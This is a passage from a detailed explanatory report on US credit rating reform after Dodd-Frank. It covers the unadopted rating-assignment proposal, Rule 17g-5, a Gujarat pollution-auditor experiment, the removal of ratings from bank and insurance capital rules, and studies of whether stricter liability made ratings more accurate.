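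But the statute tells the SEC to write the rule "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". It sets a two-year deadline for the study but none for the rule. An SEC that wasn't convinced could keep studying the idea indefinitely without rejecting it.

### The SEC's study and the 2013 roundtable

The SEC asked for comments in May 2011 and received 32 letters, six of them from rating agencies, according to JD Supra. It published its report on December 18, 2012, about five months late. The law firm Orrick summarizes the report's three options as setting up an assignment system, improving an existing program that encourages unsolicited ratings, or changing how agencies earn money.

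Reformers proposed several ways to change how rating agencies are paid. In one, large investors would own an agency, and issuers would have to buy a rating from it in addition to any other. In another, any agency could rate a new security, and the investors who bought the security would decide how to divide the issuer's fee among the agencies. A third would pay agencies from a small charge on bond sales and trades.

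The SEC's staff chose none of these options and recommended a public roundtable. Inside Mortgage Finance saw this as a sign of skepticism about assignment in *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012).

The roundtable met on May 14, 2013, with one panel for each option. That month Dayen (2013), in *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform*, complained that the agencies had so far fended off any change to their business model while issuers were shopping for ratings again. At the roundtable, Franken urged the SEC to act quickly, but no rule followed.

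### Objections to assignment

One objection is that investors might treat a government-supervised board's choice of agency as an official endorsement and do less checking of their own. The SEC's registration of agencies already has some of this effect, but an assignment would attach the apparent endorsement to a particular security. The SEC also asked the panel whether assignment would raise constitutional problems and what conflicts of interest the board itself would have (SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* (2013)). If agencies and banks could no longer lobby for individual deals, they would have a strong reason to lobby the board.

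Another objection is that an agency guaranteed a share of the work has little reason to improve. Supporters can reply that agencies now win deals partly by giving generous ratings, so ending that competition might not make ratings much less accurate. They can add that the board could reward agencies with good records, but this would be hard to do.

Suppose that one AAA security in 1,000 should default over a few years, and that a careless agency's AAA securities default at ten times that rate, or one in 100. If the agency rates 100 securities and they default independently, the chance that it still has a perfect record is:

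0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The board would see nothing wrong more than a third of the time. In reality, defaults on mortgage securities come in waves, so careless agencies could look good for years and then all look bad together. Downgrades come sooner than defaults, but each agency decides when to downgrade and could delay doing so to protect its score. The SEC also wondered whether scoring the agencies would amount to regulating the substance of their ratings, which the law forbids.

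Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that shopping for ratings inflates them but doubts that stopping issuers from choosing and paying agencies would make ratings more accurate. He suggests that revenue from investors might make them more accurate. Investor revenue would give agencies a reason to be useful to the people who rely on them, but it would bring back the free copying of ratings that made investor payment difficult in the 1970s, and investors don't always want accuracy. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce made a similar point in 2020, saying that every way of paying an agency "brings with it its own set of conflicts" (Structured Finance Association, *SFA Overview of FIMSAC Credit Ratings Subcommittee Meeting*, 2020).

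These objections justify a cautious design, perhaps a trial on one type of security, more than they justify inaction. Scoring is the hardest part, and a simple lottery doesn't need it. A lottery would remove the issuer's influence over the first rating, but it would give weak agencies as much work as strong ones.

### Rule 17g-5 and unsolicited ratings

The SEC already had a milder remedy, a 2009 rule meant to let other agencies check the work of the one the issuer hired. Rule 17g-5(a)(3) works roughly like this:

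1. An agency hired to rate a structured security lists the deal on a password-protected website.
2. The bank arranging the deal posts everything it gives the hired agency on a website of its own.
3. Any other registered agency can get access by certifying that it will use the data only for ratings. If it looks at ten or more deals in a year, it must rate at least 10% of them.
4. It can then publish an unsolicited rating, which may show investors that the paid one is too generous.

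Although the rule gives agencies the information they need to challenge each other's ratings, they have published very few unsolicited ratings. Rating a complicated security takes skilled people and a lot of time, and nobody pays for an unsolicited rating. A harsh one may also annoy a bank whose business the agency hopes to win.

In 2019 the SEC exempted some deals outside the United States from the rule. It had also heard that the program was not achieving its goals, and told its staff to evaluate the program (Kane 2020, *The SEC's Office of Credit Ratings and NRSRO Regulation*). Jessica Kane, who then ran the SEC's credit ratings office, asked whether agencies should be allowed to use the data for commentaries as well as ratings. Commentaries would be cheaper to produce, but an agency would still risk offending potential clients.

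### Where matters stand in 2026

In 2020, an SEC advisory committee revisited the question of who should pay rating agencies. It recommended more disclosure and a way for bondholders to vote on an issuer's choice of agency. Senator Elizabeth Warren had also pressed regulators to reconsider letting issuers pay for their own ratings, mainly because of the practice's role in the market for securities backed by corporate loans (Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* (2020)). The SEC adopted none of these proposals.

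Section 939F remains in the U.S. Code, as PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §78o–9* shows, but the SEC has never set up an assignment system. The SEC's list *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, which runs to April 2026, includes only one study of assignment, from 2012. An assignment system therefore cannot have caused any change in the quality of ratings since 2010.

Rating shopping may since have spread to private ratings, which investors at large never see. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state insurance regulators' joint body, compared private ratings of insurers' investments with its own assessments. Smaller agencies' ratings were notably higher on average, according to press coverage reproduced in the *ESMA public response annex*. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound". The gap is consistent with rating shopping but doesn't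 show which assessments were right.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has tested assignment on credit ratings. The nearest test was in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with high pollution potential must pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted there with the regulator's help.

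Under the old system's rules, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

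- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced. The typical re-check came ten days after the audit.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

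Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants audited under the old system and found that many of the ordinary reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, a range that would look legal but not suspiciously clean, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

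The estimates for all pollutants together imply roughly these shares of readings within the legal limit:

| | Colleges' re-checks | Auditors' reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 points |
| Plants under the new system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 points |

The difference-in-differences is:

5.4 − 28.8 = −23.4 percentage points

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new one, so better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the drop.

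About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution was an estimated 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few very dirty plants strongly influence the overall estimate, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings.

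The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly far above it. Honest reports changed behavior where plants expected serious penalties, which fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of its actions over readings above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of its actions over readings just above the limit.

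The researchers tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does and leave out some of the plants' costs.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes because every plant under the new system got all four. Testing each change alone would have required many more plants. The changes also depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, they could shop for lenient ones even with a central pool paying the fee. Without re-checks, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and skip the measurements, or take a bribe.

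There is some weaker evidence on individual parts. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, after falling through the first year. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but everyone under the new system became eligible at once, so another change at the same time could explain the jump. Auditors also reported more accurately on plants under the old system after a recent re-check there, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own.

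The experiment is good evidence that a market in which clients choose their own assessors can produce mostly honest reports once the incentives change. It is weaker evidence for the Franken amendment, which included only some of the reforms tested. The board would have assigned agencies, but nobody would have independently re-rated a sample of the securities they rated.

Re-checking a rating would also be much harder, because a second agency can offer only another forecast, whereas a college can measure the same chimney ten days later and get close to the right answer. The closest equivalent in finance is a PCAOB inspection, in which inspectors judge the auditor's work without waiting to see whether the company fails. SEC examiners can similarly check whether an agency followed its own methods, but not whether those methods are sound.

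## Removing credit ratings from financial regulation

The SEC never changed who picks the rating agency, but federal regulators carried out section 939A of Dodd-Frank, which required them to remove ratings from their own rules. Section 939A doesn't cover insurers, because the states regulate them. State regulators had already replaced ratings for one kind of security in 2009, and researchers know far more about the effects of that change than about those of the federal changes.

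### How ratings entered the rules

In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. The SEC began using ratings to set brokers' capital requirements in 1975. In 1991 it restricted money market funds, which hold short-term debt and try to keep a stable share price, almost entirely to securities with the top short-term ratings.

In 2001, bank regulators added a rule that set how much capital a bank needed for structured securities. Capital is money from a bank's owners that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $100 of ordinary mortgages needed $4 of capital. If it swapped them for $100 of AAA securities backed by similar mortgages, it needed only $1.60, even if the AAA rating was inaccurate.

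Insurance regulators once had their own office assess insurers' bonds. From January 1, 2004, they exempted investment-grade bonds that a registered agency had rated, and they soon widened the exemption (Insurance Journal, 2003). For exempt bonds, the agency's rating determined how much capital an insurer had to hold. Until 2021, a life insurer needed $390,000 of capital for $100 million of bonds rated A-, but $1.26 million if the rating was one notch lower. Murray and Nikolova, in *The Bond Pricing Implications of Rating Based Capital Requirements*, show that these requirements affect corporate bond prices by changing which bonds insurers want to buy.

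### The case for removal and the main objection

The law professor Frank Partnoy calls this extra value a "regulatory license". An agency normally has to be accurate to stay in business, because nobody would pay for a rating that investors ignore. But a bank that needs a AAA rating to reduce its required capital will want one even if it doubts the agency's judgment. If ratings didn't affect capital requirements, agencies could sell only information, so they would have more reason to be accurate. This argument is weaker if private contracts also require ratings, or if issuers can still shop for the highest one.

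The main objection to removing ratings is that regulators still need some way to tell safe bonds from risky ones. If every bond carries the same capital charge, banks have a reason to buy the riskiest. If banks and insurers judge risk themselves, they have an even more direct conflict of interest than a rating agency, because a low estimate reduces the capital they must hold. *Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that banks used internal models to lower their capital requirements without a matching fall in risk, and that life insurers used such models to overstate the value of bonds during the financial crisis.

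### What section 939A ordered

Section 939A gave every federal agency a year to review its rules on creditworthiness. Each agency then had to remove "any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute a standard of its own choosing. The work took much longer than a year, and the SEC was still removing references in 2023. The main substitutions were these:

| Rule | Before | After |
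|---|---|---|
| What money market funds may buy (SEC, 2015) | Securities in the two highest short-term rating categories, or unrated ones of similar quality | Securities that the fund's board or its delegate finds to carry minimal credit risk |
| Which bonds count as investment grade for banks (2012) | Bonds in the top four rating categories | Bonds on which the bank itself expects full and timely repayment, with a low risk of default |
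| Bank capital for structured securities (2013) | A charge based on the rating | A charge based on a formula |

The SEC lists what a money market fund should consider, including the issuer's finances, access to cash and ability to withstand a shock. Funds may still consult ratings, and they must disclose the ones they considered. Banks may use ratings too, but must do their own analysis. A bank that can't show its supervisors that it understands a structured security must hold a dollar of capital for every dollar invested.

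### The bank formula before and after

The formula for structured securities starts with the loans in the pool:

K = (1 − W) × G + 0.5 × W

G is the capital a bank would need per dollar if it held the loans directly, and W is the share of loans seriously behind on payments. For a layer that begins to lose money when the pool has lost a share A of its value, and is wiped out at a share D, the charge is:

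capital per dollar = (K / 2) × [e^(−2(A − K)/K) − e^(−2(D − K)/K)] / (D − A)

The minimum is $1.60 of capital per $100. This version applies when A is at least K. Any part of a layer below K needs a dollar of capital for each dollar.

Take a pool of ordinary mortgages, with G at 0.04. The AAA layer is safe until the pool has lost 10% of its value, and a BBB layer absorbs losses between 5% and 10%. If a tenth of the loans fall seriously behind, G rises to 0.044, because such loans carry a higher charge, and K rises from 0.04 to about 0.09. The capital needed per $100 is:

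| Layer | Ratings rule | Formula, no loans behind | Formula, 10% of loans behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | $1.60 | $1.60 | $3.95 |
| BBB | $8.00 | $22.27 | $97.76 |

Under the ratings rule, the charges would have stayed at $1.60 and $8.00 until an agency downgraded the securities. The formula raises them as soon as borrowers stop paying, and it sets high charges on thin middle layers even in good times. But it leaves out much of what an analyst would check, such as the borrowers' incomes or whether house prices look inflated. The formula would have given little warning in 2006, because a pool of recklessly made new mortgages gets the same charge as a pool of carefully made ones until borrowers start missing payments.

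### Ratings outside the federal rules

Investors still rely on credit ratings even where regulations no longer refer to them. Ratings help determine which bonds qualify for the main US investment-grade indexes, so a fund that tracks one has to follow the agencies' decisions. The Federal Reserve also relied on ratings to decide which companies were eligible for the corporate bond-buying programs it set up in 2020. Section 939A did not prevent this because it covers regulations, not the terms of emergency lending.

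International bank regulators also found ratings hard to give up. The Basel Committee, which writes the global standards, proposed relying on them less and warned about "hard-wiring" them into rules (Inside Mortgage Finance's *Basel Committee Suggests Reduced Reliance on Credit Ratings for Bank Capital Requirements*). Its final standard in 2017 kept ratings for countries that allow them and added an alternative for those that don't, chiefly the United States. In 2023 US bank regulators proposed lower capital charges on exposures to some investment-grade companies, and banks would have decided which companies qualified. That proposal never took effect. Section 939A requires any later version to avoid ratings as well.

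### How insurance regulators replaced mortgage ratings

The clearest evidence on replacing ratings comes from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Rating agencies were downgrading mortgage securities so fast that insurers' capital requirements for them would have quadrupled from 2008 to 2009. The NAIC hired the investment firm Pimco to estimate losses on securities backed by home loans, starting at the end of 2009, and BlackRock to do the same for securities backed by commercial property loans a year later. Regulators chose and paid these firms, so issuers could not shop for a generous estimate.

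The NAIC also changed how it turned an estimate into a capital requirement:

old requirement = book value × percentage for the rating category

new requirement ≈ book value − par value × (1 − expected loss)

Book value is the value at which the insurer records the security, and par value is what the borrower owes. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2020), in *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry*, give the example of a security with a par value of $100, a book value of $60 and an expected loss of 43%. The new capital requirement is about $3, which is the $60 book value minus the $57 of par value left after the expected loss. Under the old rule, a life insurer holding the same security in the lowest rating category would have needed 30% of book value, or $18.

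The change greatly reduced insurers' capital requirements. Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, estimate that it cut requirements for home-loan securities by 67%, or $7.6 billion, in 2009. In 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion in capital for all the affected mortgage securities, 81% less than the $19.36 billion the old rule would have required. Becker, Opp and Saidi put the saving at more than $18 billion in 2010 and the cut at about 92% in 2015. A study by Hanley and Nikolova found savings of $17.6 billion, according to Ellul, in *Paper Spotlight*.

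### Better estimates or a looser rule

Capital requirements can fall without regulation becoming weaker. Suppose an insurer holds two $100 bonds in a category with a 10% capital charge, and a better analysis shows that one of them belongs in a category with a 1.3% charge. The requirement falls from $20 to $11.30, and the insurer is still as well protected as regulators intended.

Becker and Opp found that the new loss estimates for mortgage securities contained some information that ratings and market prices did not, but predicted defaults no better than ratings did. Most of the saving must therefore have come from the new formula rather than from better loss estimates.

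Their example shows the flaw in the new rule. A security promises $100 but has a 5% chance of paying nothing, so it is worth about $95. An insurer that records it at $95 needs almost no capital under the rule, although it could lose the whole $95. Capital is supposed to cover losses worse than expected, but the formula covers only the part of the expected loss that the insurer has not already recognized. That might be enough for an insurer with thousands of unrelated risks, but mortgage securities tend to fail together.

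Some reduction was reasonable because an insurer that had written a security down from $100 to $60 had already taken a $40 loss, and the old rule could also require it to hold $18 in capital. But a fair adjustment for that loss would still have left a buffer against further losses.

### How insurers responded

The new rule applied only to mortgage securities, so researchers could compare them with other bonds. In the two years before the change, 92.5% of the new commercial mortgage securities that insurers bought were investment grade. In the two years after it, 47.0% were. For corporate bonds, the share slipped from 91.3% to 89.1%. The difference-in-differences from Becker and Opp's figures is:

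(47.0 − 92.5) − (89.1 − 91.3) = −43.3 percentage points

Insurers bought few new mortgage securities in those years. Becker, Opp and Saidi found that the larger effect came from insurers keeping downgraded securities that they would once have sold. The share of insurers' mortgage securities rated below investment grade rose from 22% in 2009 to 34% in 2015, while the share for their other bonds stayed near 5%. By 2015, mortgage securities made up about 8% of insurers' bond holdings but 40% of their below-investment-grade holdings.

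The formula's cutoffs provide a more precise test. For a life insurer, a security's capital charge rose from 1.3% to 4.6% when the gap between its book value and its estimated value passed 2.95%. Life insurers were between 1.2 and 6.3 percentage points more likely to sell securities just above such cutoffs than just below them. Securities on either side of a cutoff are almost equally risky, so the capital charge probably explains the difference in sales. In the published version, Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) add that financially constrained insurers were especially likely to keep downgraded mortgage securities.

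The change did help during the crisis. Hanley and Nikolova (2013), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that insurers had less need to raise outside money and became less likely to sell distressed mortgage securities. Such sales could have pushed prices down further, and prices later recovered strongly. But preventing a panic doesn't require making capital relief permanent or extending it to securities that insurers haven't yet bought.

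Pimco and BlackRock also trade bonds for their own clients, so they could have used their estimates to move prices in their favor. Becker and Opp looked for signs of this and found none. Hiring assessors directly seems to have avoided one conflict of interest, but the regulators still had a reason to be lenient, since strict requirements might have forced them to take over failing insurers.

### Private ratings

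For most other bonds, insurance regulators continued to rely on ratings, and in 2021 they replaced six categories with twenty. Life insurers had faced the same 0.39% capital charge on AAA and A- bonds, which encouraged them to buy the riskier A- bonds. The new charges were 0.16% for AAA bonds and 1.02% for A- bonds.

Finer categories also made a generous rating more valuable, and many insurers turned to private, unpublished ratings. Gschossmann and colleagues report that bonds with these ratings grew from about 5% of life insurers' bond holdings at the end of 2020 to 10.4% at the end of 2024. Insurers whose existing bonds faced larger increases in charges bought more privately rated bonds, especially if they were short of capital.

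Private ratings also appear to be inflated. Among bonds that the same company had outstanding in the same quarter, those with private ratings had capital charges about 1.9 percentage points lower, after adjusting for the bonds' terms. When a bond switched from a public to a private rating, its charge fell. Yet at the same rating, privately rated bonds paid 0.95 percentage points more interest, roughly the gap between BBB and BB bonds. Some of that extra interest could be compensation for holding bonds that are hard to sell, but the 2021 change drove insurers toward privately rated bonds, not toward hard-to-sell bonds in general. Gschossmann and colleagues estimate that correcting for inflated ratings eliminates about half of the apparent reduction in portfolio risk.

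Small agencies are at the center of the dispute. The NAIC withdrew its own report on inflated private ratings in May 2025 after agencies objected. KBRA, also known as Kroll, says it uses the same methods, committees and monitoring for private ratings as for public ones. It also says its research shows that both perform consistently. But stable ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because agencies decide when to downgrade, and outsiders can't easily check ratings they don't see.

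### Regulators' attempts to check the ratings

In 2024 more than 152,000 securities got their regulatory grade from agency ratings, according to NAIC (2026). Each agency tells the NAIC which regulatory grades its ratings correspond to, and the NAIC has had no process for checking what it is told, a practice it calls "blind reliance".

Regulators can now override individual ratings. NAIC's *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (2026) describes the main steps:

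1. A regulator or the NAIC's valuation office flags a rating that looks unreasonable.
2. If a committee of the office's experts agrees, the office asks the insurers that hold the security for information. They have 45 days, or 90 with an extension.
3. The office analyzes the security and makes its own assessment.
4. If the two assessments differ by at least three notches, a group of state regulators hears from the insurer, and from the agency if the insurer wishes, then votes on whether to reject the rating.
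5. If they reject it, another agency's rating can take its place. If there is none, the office's own assessment applies.

The process was due to start in January 2026, but the technology was not ready until later in the year, according to Baysinger, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *NAIC Report*. The NAIC expects to use the process rarely, in "only the most egregious circumstances". If an agency rates a BBB bond A-, two notches too high, a life insurer's capital charge falls by about a third, but regulators could not reject the rating for being inflated because the minimum is three notches.

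In May 2026 the NAIC also proposed testing each rating agency as a whole, and possibly no longer accepting ratings from agencies that are persistently inconsistent. Critics objected that only the SEC may regulate rating agencies and that losing an agency could disrupt markets. The NAIC replied that it did not intend to tell agencies which methods to use, and asked its staff for a revised plan. It still depends on the agencies' ratings. After a security breach in June, some agencies stopped sending it data, and until August it had to suspend grading any investment that relied on a rating.

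Regulators have also retreated from doing the analysis themselves. In 2023 the NAIC decided to model every collateralized loan obligation (CLO), a security backed by a pool of corporate loans. It did so because an insurer could need less capital to hold every layer of a CLO than to hold the loans inside it. The NAIC postponed the plan several times, and in August 2026 it adopted new capital charges that still depend on agencies' ratings. The charges range from 0.04% in the best category to 92.56% in the worst, with a surcharge for some thin layers. Its staff then proposed dropping the modeling for CLOs with eligible ratings.

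The new charges could close the gap without a model for each deal if the ratings are sound. But steeper charges will increase the reward for finding an agency that gives generous ratings if agencies inflate them. The NAIC is now turning to other asset-backed securities, and life insurers were already resisting a proposed change to the capital rules for those securities in October (St. Clair 2026, *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments*).

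## Credit ratings after Dodd-Frank: more accurate or only more cautious

Besides removing credit ratings from federal rules, Dodd-Frank tried to make them more accurate by supervising rating agencies more closely and making bad ratings more costly for them.

### New duties and new liability

Section 932 requires an agency to set up internal controls over how it produces ratings, keep sales staff out of rating decisions, and publish more about its methods and past accuracy. If an analyst goes to work for an issuer within a year of helping to rate it, the agency must check whether the conflict of interest affected the rating. The SEC must examine every registered agency each year. It can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for one class of securities if the agency's ratings of that class are inaccurate.

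Section 933 makes it easier to sue rating agencies for fraud. Agencies had successfully argued that ratings were opinions protected as free speech, so an investor had to show that the agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Under section 933, a suit can go forward if the investor shows that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation of the security or to verify the facts with an independent source.

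Section 939G went further for ratings quoted in the documents that issuers file to sell securities. It abolished an SEC rule that had exempted rating agencies from liability as experts under the Securities Act of 1933. The Act lets investors sue experts, such as auditors, over errors in the parts of those documents that the experts certified, without having to prove intent to deceive.

The liability provisions took effect in July 2010. The SEC didn't finish its rules on internal controls until August 2014, so studies of the first few years measure how rating agencies responded to the threat of lawsuits and penalties more than the effect of better procedures.

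### The asset-backed market in July 2010

An issuer can't name someone as an expert without written consent, and the rating agencies refused to give it. Companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the ratings out of their filings, but an SEC rule required issuers of asset-backed securities to disclose any rating that the sale depended on. The market for these securities froze, as Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) recount in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*.

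On July 22, 2010, the day after President Obama signed Dodd-Frank, SEC staff responded to a request from Ford's finance company by saying they would not recommend enforcement action against issuers that left ratings out of their prospectuses. The relief was supposed to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely. Section 939G of Dodd-Frank is still law, but it has little effect because issuers keep ratings out of the documents it covers.

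Dimitrov and his coauthors see the agencies' refusal as a sign that strict penalties can deprive investors of information. Investors lost little information in this case because the agencies kept publishing their ratings elsewhere. The episode mainly shows that it is hard to impose strict liability on a gatekeeper when the law requires issuers to obtain its consent and the gatekeeper can refuse.

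### Why penalties might make ratings less useful

Dimitrov and his coauthors tested two predictions. Under the "disciplining hypothesis", an agency that fears penalties does more research, so its ratings become more accurate. Under the "reputation hypothesis", the agency protects itself by giving lower ratings whatever its research shows, and investors learn less from them. The reputation hypothesis draws on the economist Stephen Morris's model of advisers who shade their advice to avoid looking biased.

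Rating agencies could become more cautious without becoming more accurate because the penalties are one-sided. An agency may face investor lawsuits and an SEC investigation if a company it rated highly defaults, but if a company it rated poorly repays its debts, only that company is likely to complain.

Suppose an agency thinks a company has a probability p of defaulting. It loses L if it gives a high rating and the company defaults, and C, perhaps a client's future business, if it gives a low rating and the company repays. It will then give a high rating only if:

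p × L < (1 − p) × C, or p < C / (C + L)

If L is nine times C, the cutoff is a 10% chance of default. If a new law raises L to 49 times C, the cutoff falls to 2%, although the agency knows no more about the company than before.

Take 1,000 invented companies, of which 800 have a 1% chance of default, 160 have a 5% chance and 40 have a 25% chance. Under the stricter cutoff, the middle group moves from high ratings to low ones:

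| Rating and outcome | What the agency risks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low rating, company defaults (correct warning) | Nothing | 10 | 18 |
| Low rating, company repays (false warning) | An unhappy client | 30 | 182 |
| High rating, company defaults (missed default) | Lawsuits and SEC penalties | 16 | 8 |
| High rating, company repays | Nothing | 944 | 792 |

A quarter of the companies with low ratings used to default, and now only 9% do, so a downgrade should alarm investors less. But the number of missed defaults has halved. Investors who want only very safe bonds are better off, while 152 sound companies probably have to pay more to borrow. If the penalties had made the agency do better research instead, it would have tried to identify the eight companies in the middle group that were going to default.

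### The evidence from corporate bonds

Dimitrov and his coauthors examined 26,625 ratings, including upgrades, downgrades and reaffirmations, that Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave to US companies' bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. About 30% came after Dodd-Frank. The sample leaves out banks and other financial companies. To compare similar companies before and after the law, the researchers fitted an equation of this form:

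log(odds of a rating below a given grade) = b × (1 after Dodd-Frank, 0 before) + profitability, debt, size and share-price risk + agency effect

The estimate of b was 0.171, so the odds of a rating below investment grade rose by a factor of e^0.171, or 1.19. A company that previously had a 50% chance of such a rating would now have a chance of about 54%.

They also counted false warnings, which they defined as ratings below investment grade on bonds that did not default within a year, and measured how far prices fell when an agency downgraded a company. The right-hand column of the table covers ratings by Moody's and S&P in the industries where Fitch had the smallest market share:

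| Measure | All industries | Industries where Fitch was weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade | 1.19 times as high | 2.27 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high | 8.21 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% | From 1.49% to 0.40% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% | Smaller by 2.98 percentage points |

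Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly.

The two hypotheses predict opposite relationships between Fitch's market share and the fall in ratings. Becker and Milbourn had found that Moody's and S&P gave more generous ratings in industries where Fitch was a strong competitor, so if Dodd-Frank had corrected inflated ratings, ratings should have fallen most in those industries. Instead, they fell most where Moody's and S&P faced little competition and so had the most future income to protect. In the other industries, rating levels did not change significantly.

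This is the study's best evidence for the reputation hypothesis, but Bae and his coauthors disputed the link between Fitch's share and inflated ratings. The study also sorts companies into only 11 industries, so anything unusual about a few industries in those years could affect the result.

The false-warning result mostly shows again that ratings were lower. Hardly any bonds default within a year, even risky ones, so almost every rating below investment grade counts as a false warning. Nearly 45% of all ratings before Dodd-Frank were false warnings by this definition. Dimitrov and colleagues admit that the definition is strict. They got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and counted only bonds rated B+ or lower, but those tests have much the same problem.

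The study also could not detect the improvement Congress most wanted, fewer defaults among highly rated securities, because none of the investment-grade bonds in its sample defaulted within a year of being rated, either before or after the law. It left out mortgage securities and other structured products, whose ratings had failed in the crisis, and Dimitrov and colleagues say their results may not apply to those.

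### Other explanations for stricter ratings

Rating agencies had been getting stricter with companies for years before Dodd-Frank. Alp (2013) found that agencies tightened their standards in 2002, after Enron and WorldCom collapsed, and that by 2007 this had lowered ratings by about 1.5 notches for companies with the same characteristics. Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2014) estimated a drop of about three notches between 1985 and 2009.

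Ratings had already been falling by an eighth of a notch a year, or three notches in 24 years. In Dimitrov and colleagues' study, the midpoints of the periods before and after Dodd-Frank are about three years apart, so the old trend alone would have lowered ratings by roughly 0.4 notches. That could account for much of the modest average change they found.

A steady trend doesn't explain the timing as well. The results grew stronger when Dimitrov and colleagues moved the start of the "after" period from July 2009, when Congress received the first draft of the bill, to July 2010, when the bill became law. A steady trend would have given about the same results with either date. They also ran the same tests around the 2001 recession. Ratings became stricter then too, but not especially where Fitch was weak, and share prices reacted to downgrades about as much as before.

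The smaller price reactions are harder to interpret. The period before Dodd-Frank includes the worst months of the financial crisis, when bad news moved prices sharply, and the companies' share prices were less volatile afterward. The crisis may also have made investors lose faith in ratings. A study by Cathcart, El-Jahel and Evans, which Dimitrov and colleagues cite, found that markets treated corporate ratings as less credible after 2008. Investors who distrust an agency will react less to its downgrades even if the downgrades are as accurate as before.

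Ratings were also losing some of their regulatory importance. If Moody's and S&P disagree about whether a bond is investment grade, a third rating, usually from Fitch, can decide its classification. *The Game Changer* found that after Dodd-Frank, fewer companies near the investment-grade boundary sought a third rating, and those ratings affected borrowing costs much less. Part of a rating's effect on prices had apparently come from the rules that depended on it. However, regulators made many of the changes under section 939A after Dimitrov and colleagues' sample ended, so the decline in regulatory importance can explain only some of their results.

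Later research is less negative. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, also used price reactions to rating changes but accounted for the complexity of the securities. They found that the effect of Dodd-Frank depended on complexity and that ratings became more informative in some cases, so a general claim that the law made ratings worse is hard to defend.

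Pressure on the rating agencies seems to have improved their ratings earlier, after Sarbanes-Oxley. The agencies downgraded companies sooner, predicted defaults more accurately and changed their ratings less erratically, according to Cheng and Neamtiu (2009). Sarbanes-Oxley only ordered a study of the agencies, so public criticism and the threat of regulation may have been enough. The 2002 shift to stricter ratings that Alp found may therefore have been partly an improvement.

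Stricter ratings seem to have discouraged some companies from borrowing and investing. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) used difference-in-differences to compare low-rated companies with similar unrated ones. The low-rated companies borrowed and invested significantly less after Dodd-Frank. Companies choose whether to get a rating, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with sound companies cutting back because they feared a downgrade.

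Agencies probably did become more cautious in rating corporate bonds in the first two years after Dodd-Frank, at least where Moody's and S&P dominated. The evidence that their ratings became less informative is weaker.

### What SEC examiners find

The annual examinations were meant to improve agencies' procedures directly. According to the SEC (2025), examiners must cover eight areas, including whether an agency follows its own methods, how it manages conflicts of interest and how it handles complaints. In 2024 they also looked closely at how agencies test their models, monitor old ratings and rate securities backed by commercial property, because many offices were empty. Each agency receives a letter with recommendations, and staff can refer serious problems to the SEC's enforcement division.

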